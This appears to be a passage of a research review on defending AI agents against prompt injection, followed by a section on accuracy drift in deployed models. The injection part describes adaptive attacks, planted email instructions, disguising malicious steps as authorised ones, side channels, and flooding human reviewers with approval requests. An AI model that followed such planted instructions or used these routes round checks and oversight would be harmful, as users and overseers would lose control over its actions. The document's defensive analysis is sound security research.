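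Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this adaptive test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable has classifiers that detect dangerous requests about hacking and route them to Opus 4.8, and they rerouted about 64% of the requests in this test. The attacker could often fool Opus 4.8, but none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. The classifiers, which are meant to guard against malicious users, therefore exposed honest users to a model that was easier to manipulate.

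Tests of a whole product can give much better results. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts each, when its strongest safeguards were on. These safeguards combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reported no successful attacks against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, but its headline is too strong. Zero failures in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.7%. The attackers in Fable 5.1's test had also developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the new safeguards.

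In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood all 200 attempts per scenario in a test where agents operate a computer's graphical interface, and Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The increase seems more likely to come from a stronger attacker than from a far weaker model, but these figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

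### What an imperfect defence is worth

Developers of these defences can reasonably reply that no defence is perfect and that one is useful if it makes attacks rarer or harder to carry out. The evidence supports this for attackers who try many targets. In tests of Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, Anthropic found that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered. The company's older safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. If the same rates held for 1,000 agents that each encountered one such attack, the improved safeguards would reduce the number of successful attacks from 80 to 14.

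The benefit is smaller when an attacker can keep trying against one target. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8% of attempts, but it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would need about eight tries per success instead of two, and an automated attacker can make six more tries with almost no effort.

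They cost more if somebody notices the failures. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker blocked for good. The chance of success before being blocked is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With d = 0.2, an attacker with a 56.9% success rate per attempt gets through 87% of the time, and one with a 12.8% rate gets through 42% of the time. If nobody reacts to failures, both eventually succeed. The probes are therefore much more useful to an office that investigates their alarms than to one that only discards the suspicious message. Investigation works less well if the attacker can return under a new name, or can practise on another agent first, as the results on web agents suggest.

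Combining defences can also help against attackers with limited time. In the email competition, far fewer teams beat all the defences together than beat a text classifier alone. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several classifiers combined, but they recommend classifiers as one layer of defence because classifiers stop unsophisticated attacks.

This protection increases false alarms, much as adversarial training reduces an image classifier's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues retrained one of their detectors, WARD, on their own attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from about 90% to zero, but the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one type of agent and from 1% to 77% for the other. An agent that stops at most pop-ups would be of little use on the web. The test did not include attacks adapted to the retrained detector,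 so the zero success rate may overstate the protection.

Classifiers that stop users from misusing a model have the same problem. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when the writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", a weaker model answered because a safety filter had flagged the question. Anthropic soon fixed that case. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. If so, better classifiers can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through, and the trade-off is less rigid than the WARD result suggests.

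It is harder to establish how often attackers get past these classifiers in real use. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher presented examples of Fable 5 apparently producing forbidden material, Anthropic replied that some of the text came from elsewhere and the rest was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use and found no bypass that produced truly dangerous content, though such a review can miss some.

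Willison thinks that training models to resist injection is the wrong approach, and that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model. The later results suggest that training and classifiers are more useful than he allows, since they now stop almost all recycled attacks. His assumption still looks right for an attacker who prepares for a particular system, and the damage then depends on what the tricked model has permission to do.

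## Experiments on limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Fixed rules in the software around an email assistant can stop it from leaking a client's contract, even if an attacker has fooled the assistant. In several experiments, such rules stopped nearly all planted instructions from taking effect. However, they also block useful work and do little against an attacker who only wants to mislead the user.

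### Why the rules belong outside the model

Adaptive attacks have beaten most defences that rely on a model's own judgement, and there is a simple argument that better models cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose an assistant reads "Send the contract to this address" in a document. It should obey if the lawyer wrote the document, but not if a stranger did. A check that sees only the words must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses this argument to prove that no fixed check of this kind can guarantee that an agent never takes an unauthorised action. The surrounding software can supply the missing information by recording who wrote the document.

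Programmers fixed the comparable weakness in databases by setting the structure of a query before inserting any user text, so the text could not become a command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that natural language has no grammar that would allow the same fix inside a language model. They trace the newer defences for agents to security principles from the 1970s.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. For example, an assistant summarising email needs to read messages but not send them. A second principle is to separate trusted from untrusted data, so that a stranger's text cannot authorise an important action. Both principles depend on a checkpoint that every action must pass, which security engineers call a reference monitor. It is reliable only if no action can bypass it, attackers cannot alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

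In 2025, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations turned these principles into six design patterns for agents, which Willison (2025) summarised in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent can start actions but never sees their results |
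| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside content |
| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one document and return a limited answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads the untrusted text |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, and software tracks where each value came from |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text from the model's context once the task no longer needs it |

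Stricter patterns make agents less useful. An action selector cannot read email at all, while an agent that plans first can send today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry could corrupt the text of that email but not change who receives it. Tight limits on what an agent can read may also be less safe than they look. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent sees outside software only as a formal description, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts this is short enough, because a creative attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name.

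### CaMeL and the email assistant

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, follows the code-then-execute pattern. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the last email, has a second model extract Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address. The program is complete before any model reads the email. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the agent won't forward it, because the program has no step for doing so.

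The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email. It has no tools, and its output must be in the form of an email address. An attacker can still fool it into returning the wrong address. Willison's dual LLM design from 2023 had this flaw, so in this attack the agent would have sent its message to the attacker.

CaMeL deals with this by labeling data. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it. The last email is labeled untrusted because strangers can write emails. The quarantined model extracted the address from that email, so the address is untrusted too.

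Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. In this example, the rules always allow the agent to fetch an email, but allow it to send one only to a trusted recipient. If the extracted address is unknown, the software can ask the lawyer to approve the reminder. A law office's known contacts may well include opposing counsel, so a rule for confidential documents should also check who may read each one.

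Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace messaging) accounts. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Some of the extra cost may be avoidable, because a smaller, cheaper model could read emails, which is easier than planning.

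CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels, which leak private data through an agent's visible behaviour rather than the contents of its messages. In one, a private value indirectly affects an action that outsiders can see. For example, a program might fetch a public web page only if a private email mentions a merger. The request contains no secret, but the page's owner could learn of the merger from receiving it. In the other, an attacker makes an error depend on private data and learns something about that data from whether the program continues. The developers also discuss leaks through timing, which their implementation reduces.

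### FIDES and the cost of strict checks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, presents FIDES, a system that also tracks labels on data but lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

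FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. Suppose the lawyer asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model sees only the names of the variables that contain the emails. It has a quarantined model answer "Is there a meeting request?" with yes or no, and reads only that answer. A malicious email can cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction to forward the mailbox. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

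Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected the benchmark's scoring errors, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent with no checks on its actions, and 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off. With checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding untrusted text mainly helped the agent get more work done under them:

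| Tasks completed, without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

The fall from 84% to 50% seems larger than the "modest" loss the researchers describe. Some of it was intentional, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The study predates today's models, which would probably do better still.

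The perfect security result also relied on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues knew which data fields the benchmark's attacks targeted and marked them all as untrusted. A real operator doesn't know this and must decide in advance which fields strangers can influence. Narisetty and colleagues add that if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the labels are wrong from the start, because these systems trust everything in the user's request.

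### Progent's permissions

Progent limits an agent's permissions without tracking where data came from. Its rules list the tools the agent may call and the values it may pass to them, and a language model writes these rules from the user's request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list turns out to require posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes permission to read emails and post messages. It later narrows the Slack permission to one recipient. When one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, the software blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

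An attacker could try to fool the rule-writing model too, so Progent uses a solver, a program that tests logical conditions exactly, to check whether each proposed rule change would allow anything new. Changes that add permissions need approval, while those that only remove permissions take effect automatically. But the rules in the example do not restrict the text of the Slack message, so a planted instruction could still change what the summary says.

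On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other agent scenarios, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent with few changes, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require them to rebuild the part of the agent that plans.

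Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every request for new permissions approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. This made the tests harder, but it also switched off the safeguard that gives Progent its formal guarantee, so the low attack success rates depended partly on the rule-writing model's ability to recognise attacks. When the researchers aimed three kinds of adaptive attack at that model, the attack success rate rose only slightly.

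### A small adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the writer of Progent's rules. Their adaptive attack tried to get the rule-writing model to permit the malicious action by presenting it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

| Simulated account | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
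|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did not raise the average, but the test was small. It used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, combined with the attacks for that environment, and only one adaptive template. The office tasks could not test Progent because the agent ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. In the other two environments, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one in banking and worse in Slack. Repeating the whole study three times gave stable results for these tasks, but does not show that the results would hold for others.

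Narisetty and colleagues also suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low rate may partly reflect a weak attack. They did not try an attack that reaches its goal using only permitted actions. The defense also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Why the INFUSE results look so different

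In October 2026, a larger benchmark, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), seemed to contradict these results. It tested agents that type commands into a computer's shell, using 40 tasks such as fixing bugs and setting up software. The researchers hid 56 kinds of attack in files, settings and program output. Across 19 models, attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average.

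For an additional test, the researchers built versions of CaMeL and Progent for the shell and ran each on 200 combinations of task and attack:

| Attack success rate | No defence | CaMeL-style version | Progent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
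| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

None of the reductions is large enough to distinguish from chance. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the only clear change, an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent version. This model's baseline may be misleading, because a spending limit had cut its runs short in the main benchmark and kept its attack rate low.

The adaptations explain part of the conflict. In the CaMeL-style version, the agent read untrusted text and chose its own commands as usual, while a filter compared those commands with a policy based on the user's request. This version left out CaMeL's separate planner, which writes a program in advance, and the quarantined model that reads untrusted text, so it is hardly a test of CaMeL. The Progent version was closer to the original, but it had to break free-form shell commands into parts and guess their effects, whereas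 the original checks named tools with clearly defined inputs. Its rules fitted the tasks badly, and GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 54% without a defence to 17% with this one. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to these adaptations.

The scoring may matter even more. An AI judge read each agent's reasoning and commands, and counted an attack as successful if the agent followed a planted instruction even partially. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the filter blocked the harmful command. Costa and colleagues had found a similar fault in AgentDojo, which sometimes scored blocked calls as successful attacks. INFUSE has a separate check for damage, such as altered files, but Nguyen and colleagues report only the judge's figures for this comparison.

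*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a study from November 2026 by Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), gives an idea of how much this can distort a result. They recorded separately how often a model proposed the attacker's action and how often the action took effect. Their test had 13 tasks and two small models, with 156 attacks on each model for each defence:

| Rules outside the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B: proposed | Qwen2.5-1.5B: carried out | Qwen2.5-7B: proposed | Qwen2.5-7B: carried out |
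|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Careful checks on what the agent passes to each tool | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the user's exact task | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The strictest rules would have looked almost useless if Aljumaily and colleagues had counted only proposals. INFUSE's scoring also favours defences that change the model itself. One of those, MetaSecAlign, cut attack success in the same study from 25.8% to 11.5% on a smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one.

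How well limits work also depends on the tasks. A shell command can do almost anything, so a list of permitted tools achieves little when the shell is the only tool. Some INFUSE attacks closely resemble the work the user asked for, such as listing an outdated, vulnerable version of a package in a project's requirements. A rule that lets the agent edit the requirements cannot easily stop this. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded and tried them on two commercial coding agents with more structured tools. Only 22% still worked, although these agents also differ in other ways.

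INFUSE is therefore weak evidence against the original designs of CaMeL and Progent, which worked well with email, banking and messaging tools. It is better evidence that developers cannot simply transfer the same protection to coding agents, which have much broader powers. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to run both systems in full on the same tasks and count only the damage done.

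Even for structured tools, the quality of the rules matters a great deal. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested their rules against 33 effective attack variants, including some that disguised forbidden addresses or file paths. Simple checks let through 18, careful checks let through 6, and permissions tied to the exact task let through 1.

### Lies that break no rule

In that study, the only attacks that got past the strictest rules were on a task where the agent had to write a report on pressure readings. The planted text made it write a false report. The agent had permission to write the report, and the rules could not check whether the contents were true. With Qwen2.5-7B, all 12 attacks on this task succeeded, out of 156 attacks across 13 tasks.

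This kind of attack could badly hurt a law office. Suppose a stranger's email says that a hearing has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and the assistant includes the new date in its morning summary. The assistant has done only what the lawyer asked, but the lawyer may miss the hearing. The danger lasts longer if the assistant saves the false date in its memory. FIDES has the same limitation. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary without breaking their basic rule. They could require the agent to pass only trusted values to tools, but then the assistant could not send anyone a summary of outside email.

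CaMeL and Progent leave such attacks out of their threat models. In evaluating Progent, Shi and colleagues also removed two AgentDojo attacks that steered an agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's information could simply falsify it, and that a person would be fooled as well. This is a fair reason not to count these attacks against Progent, but without them its 1.0% rate doesn't measure how often attackers can mislead the user.

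Attackers can also misuse permissions they have. A client with permission to request appointment changes can request a harmful one, and a system that checks only permissions will allow it. To catch false or harmful requests, the office needs to check them against an independent source, such as the court's calendar, or with a person who knows the case.

### What human approval adds

CaMeL and Progent both ask the user to decide when their rules cannot. In the strongest result for human approval, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0% by having a person review Progent's initial rules and every request for new permissions. But they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unlimited payments or add a malicious address to the permitted recipients. The result shows that good decisions by the reviewer would be enough to stop these attacks,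 but the experiment did not test whether busy lawyers would make them.

Willison, discussing CaMeL, warns that people who constantly receive approval requests may start to approve everything. He mentions that even a security researcher fell for a fraudulent message while jet-lagged. Fewer requests should help people pay attention, and only 6% of the changes to Progent's rules needed approval. Some requests are still hard to judge. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues think people would struggle to tell them apart.

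An attacker can exploit this by causing many requests. If a reviewer independently misses one bad request in ten, the chance of at least one mistake is 65% after ten requests and 88% after twenty. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who starts with this error rate and becomes less careful as requests accumulate. When approval was the only protection, a fully compromised agent eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Automatic refusal after a set number of requests limited the damage:

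| Requests allowed before automatic refusal | Runs with a severe action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 73% |
| No limit | 100% |

Approval worked much better when added to strict rules, which prevented all severe actions in the simulation. Asking a person to review further actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the remaining successful attacks from 23% to 9% of runs, but required more than one request for every two ordinary tasks. These figures depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave, so they can help compare designs but cannot predict how often a real office would make a mistake. None of these studies measured how ordinary users decide.

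The wording of approval requests may matter as much as their number. Dongol's proofs support approving the exact message rather than each use of the sending tool. For the law office, this would mean showing the lawyer the recipient, the full text and any attachments before the assistant writes to a new address. The lawyer could then spot a wrong recipient quite easily, but would have to check the court's calendar to notice a wrong hearing date.

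## Long-term measurements of models in use

Researchers can use experiments to find out what an attacker could do to a model, but to learn how quickly an undisturbed model loses accuracy in ordinary use, they have to keep measuring the same model for months or years. In the few published measurements, some models declined within half a year, while others stayed accurate for several years.

### Four hospital systems over 18 to 24 months

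In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. System A predicts whether an inpatient will move to intensive care within 24 hours, a task similar to that of the hospital model in earlier examples. System B predicts sepsis, System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions. Nobody retrained the models or changed their inputs, alarm thresholds or purpose during the study.

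The study's main measure of calibration was the calibration slope. To find it, statisticians compare predictions with outcomes using the formula

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds the model predicted,

where b is the slope and a is the intercept. A perfectly calibrated model has b = 1 and a = 0. If b is below 1, the model's predictions are too extreme, so its high and low risks are further apart than they should be.

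| System | Measure | Before deployment | First six months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, intensive care | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| A, intensive care | Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| B, sepsis | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| C, diagnosis | Calibration slope | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
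| D, scans | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| D, scans | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, calibration clearly declined first. In the first six months, their AUROC fell by only 0.01, which could be chance, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13, well outside the margin of error. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the decline during those six months. The kidney-injury models that Guan and colleagues cite followed a similar pattern.

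Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration declined before ranking in all four systems is too strong. System C's early calibration slope of 0.93 is barely distinguishable from 1, the value for perfect calibration. In System D, ranking declined first, with AUROC falling by 0.03 in the first six months while the calibration slope was still compatible with 1. A hospital therefore needs to track both calibration and ranking.

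The margins of error may also be too narrow. System A made about 12 predictions per patient and System B about 16, and predictions for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. Kopanitsa treats each prediction as the unit of analysis. If the margins were calculated as though these predictions were independent, the calculation overstated how much information they contain.

### What a slope of 0.71 means for a patient

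After six months, System A had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. Suppose both numbers come from a single fit of the formula. A predicted risk of 80% means odds of 4:1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The actual log odds are then

0.71 × 1.386 − 0.36 = 0.624,

which corresponds to a risk of 65%. In the same way, a predicted 50% means 41%, and a predicted 10% means 13%. Predictions of about 22% are correct, those above are too high, and those below are too low.

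But Kopanitsa does not state whether the two numbers come from one fit. Statisticians often estimate the intercept separately, with the slope held at 1, to check whether a model overstates or understates risk on average. In that case, −0.36 would mean that the actual odds were on average 0.70 times the predicted odds. If a typical prediction was 10%, it would correspond to a true risk of about 7%, and a predicted 80% would correspond to about 50%.

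System A overstates high risks under both interpretations, but the two have opposite consequences for low risks. Most of its predictions were probably low, since only about 9% preceded a move to intensive care. If a predicted risk of 10% is really 13%, the system may miss patients who need help, but if it is really 7%, the system raises too many alarms. The hospital can't tell which is true from the two summary numbers alone, so it would need to compare predicted and observed risks at each level.

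### Why missing inputs tracked the decline

Kopanitsa also found that calibration was worse, with a lower slope, when more of the model's inputs were missing at the time of prediction. On a standardised scale where zero means no association, the figure was −0.42 for System A, −0.38 for B, −0.24 for C and −0.21 for D. Data delays had a similar association in every system except C. The figures for changes in patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

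Missing inputs could produce this pattern. Suppose the earlier model, which gives patients a 10% risk if their blood lactate is normal and a 30% risk if it is raised, scores 500 patients of each kind. The laboratory slows down, so one result in five is missing when the model runs, and the software fills the gap with a normal value. Now 100 patients with raised lactate get a score of 10%, and 30 of them deteriorate. The group scored at 10% grows to 600 patients, of whom 80, or 13%, deteriorate.

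The calibration slope in this example drops from 1 to 0.76, while AUROC drops only from 0.66 to 0.63. The patients are the same, so a monitor that tracks their age and sex would detect no change. In Systems A and B, recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes were missing increasingly often. The study does not show that the software handled those gaps as it does in the example.

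Demographics are also a crude measure of change. The average age of a hospital's patients probably shifts little in two years, and a model that uses age can account for some of that shift. The outcome rate was a somewhat better indicator, with figures of −0.18 in System A and −0.16 in System B.

This does not prove that missing data caused the decline. A new records system, for example, could delay laboratory results and also change how doctors treat patients. Missing data and delays often changed before calibration did, which would make them useful as a warning, but a common cause could have affected the data and delays first. Each system provided only about 18 to 24 monthly measurements. All four belonged to the same organisation, so a single software upgrade or staff shortage could have affected them all. Another hospital with different software might see a different pattern.

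The doctors' response to the predictions may also have contributed. Ward teams review the patients System A flags and can treat them early. If early treatment prevents one in five moves to intensive care among patients scored at 80%, only 64% of those patients will be moved. The model would seem to overstate the risk even though its predictions helped patients. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but does not model it. An experiment could separate some of these explanations, for example by speeding up the data supply on randomly chosen wards and comparing their slopes with those of the other wards.

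### Outcomes that arrive late

In Kopanitsa's study, the typical wait for outcomes was 1 to 3 days for System A, 3 to 14 days for B, 2 to 8 weeks for C and 7 to 30 days for D.

The wait can be much longer outside medicine. US federal prisons use a risk score called PATTERN to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The Department of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* measured reoffending one, two and three years after release. US law requires a new review every year, but the data in it can be several years old. The next edition, the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, came out in August 2024 and covered people released in the 2019 fiscal year, the last of whom had left prison almost five years earlier. That review could not have detected a loss of accuracy for people released in 2022.

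### The 91% figure

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that quality declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of a dataset and a type of model. The study did not measure deployed models, though people often quote it as evidence that 91% of them fail.

The researchers used 32 historical datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested four types of model on each: a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. For each of the 128 combinations of dataset and model, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained a model on the year of data before a random date, then tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time.

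The measure of decline was

E_rel = (mean squared error at the later time) / (mean squared error at the time of training).

A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled, so the typical error is about 41% larger. Vela and colleagues do not state how far the ratio had to rise before they counted a combination as degraded. A ratio of 1.1 would mean a typical error about 5% larger, which many users would not notice.

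The 128 combinations are also not a representative sample of the models that companies and hospitals use. Flight delays account for 60 of them. All the models predicted a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and none classified images or wrote text. The simulations did not include the retraining that a careful operator would do.

The study is better evidence that models can decline without an obvious change in the data. Vela and colleagues chose datasets with no abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted and kept only models that were accurate at first. Some still became much worse after performing well for a long time. On one dataset, the linear model stayed accurate for several years, while the neural network began to degrade after about one. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but individual errors became more variable, so a monitor that tracked only the typical error would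 have missed the problem.

### Retrained and neglected models outside medicine

A system can stay accurate for a long time if its developers keep retraining it. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a deployed system that detects malicious internet domains, which criminals register for scams and malware. Its developers retrain it every day on a week of recent data and report consistently high precision (the share of flagged domains that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious domains that the system flags) since deployment.

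The developers also tested the model without retraining. Precision stayed within 3% of its original level on average for three weeks, although the decline became noticeable after 14 days. They recommend retraining at least every two weeks if daily retraining is not possible.

These results do not conflict with the hospital study. The stable figures for *MANTIS* come from a process that replaces the model every day, whereas Kopanitsa deliberately excluded models that staff frequently retrained and studied ones left unchanged. The three-week test is closer to the hospital study, but it is too short to show what would happen over two years.

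Results were less encouraging at the travel company Booking.com, which tested models that had no scheduled retraining against simple, cheap alternatives in experiments on live users. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) reports that in most cases the alternative was no worse, within a set margin, although the original models had beaten simple alternatives in their first tests. The company concluded that the models had degraded.

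Live experiments of this kind are good evidence of how much a model helps now, because both groups of users face the same season, prices and website. They are weaker evidence that the model has decayed, because its measured benefit can shrink for other reasons. Companies tend to launch models that did well in early tests, and some of those results will have been due to luck. The rest of the website may also have improved, leaving less for the model to contribute. Whatever the cause, the company was paying to run complex models that were mostly no better than simple ones.

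### Repeated tests of hosted language models

The law office's email assistant uses an application programming interface (API) to reach a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers. The model's parameters do not degrade with use, but the provider can replace the model, change its settings or move it to different hardware without the office noticing.

The best-known early measurement compared versions of ChatGPT from March and June 2023. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the two. Because the versions were openly different, the comparison measured the effect of an update rather than the decay of one model.

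Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested one fixed version of GPT-4o. From August to October 2025, they asked it the same physics question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours, collecting 6,930 answers. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no significant upward or downward trend over the three months.

They also report daily and weekly cycles that explain about 20% of the variation in the averages, and suggest that the provider may save computing power at busy times. The evidence for the cycles seems weak. They tested about 87 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so about four should pass by chance, and six passed. Their figures also imply that the ten-answer averages had a variance of about 0.0069, while random differences between answers would produce about 0.0068 on their own,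 which leaves very little variation for a real cycle to explain.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also found little effect of timing. They collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, and the time of collection explained almost none of the differences in correctness.

Newer models were also fairly steady over a shorter period. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues gave 16 models a set of about 100 short tasks from 17 to 31 August 2026, testing most of the models every day. Scores moved up and down enough to change the ranking, but no model consistently improved or declined. Two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, perhaps because they could not read images and took only 35 of the tasks. With so few tasks, one changed answer could move their average by up to five percentage points. Two weeks is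 too short to rule out a slow decline.

Changes do appear over longer periods. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. Their software sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the software compared each day's averages with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if the difference was far larger than usual.

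Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 affected models with published parameters, which customers might expect to stay the same. None of the 37 affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which included the GPT-4o version that Tschisgale and Wulff tested over part of the same period. Two of the providers the researchers contacted replied that they could not share details.

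New hardware, a new system prompt or even an improvement might set off an alarm of this kind, so an alarm does not mean that the model got worse. One alarm seems to have come from a trivial change in how the software split text into tokens. Because the threshold is high, the method could also miss small changes. It is cheap enough to run every hour, but after an alarm somebody has to test whether the model still does its job.

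*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly tested GPT models over 18 months on the same task, predicting the band gap of materials, a property that affects how well they conduct electricity. The largest deviation from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The 43% deviation came from a change to the endpoint on 20 November 2024. This jump was sudden, unlike the gradual decline in the hospital systems, so a test the day before would have given an operator no warning.

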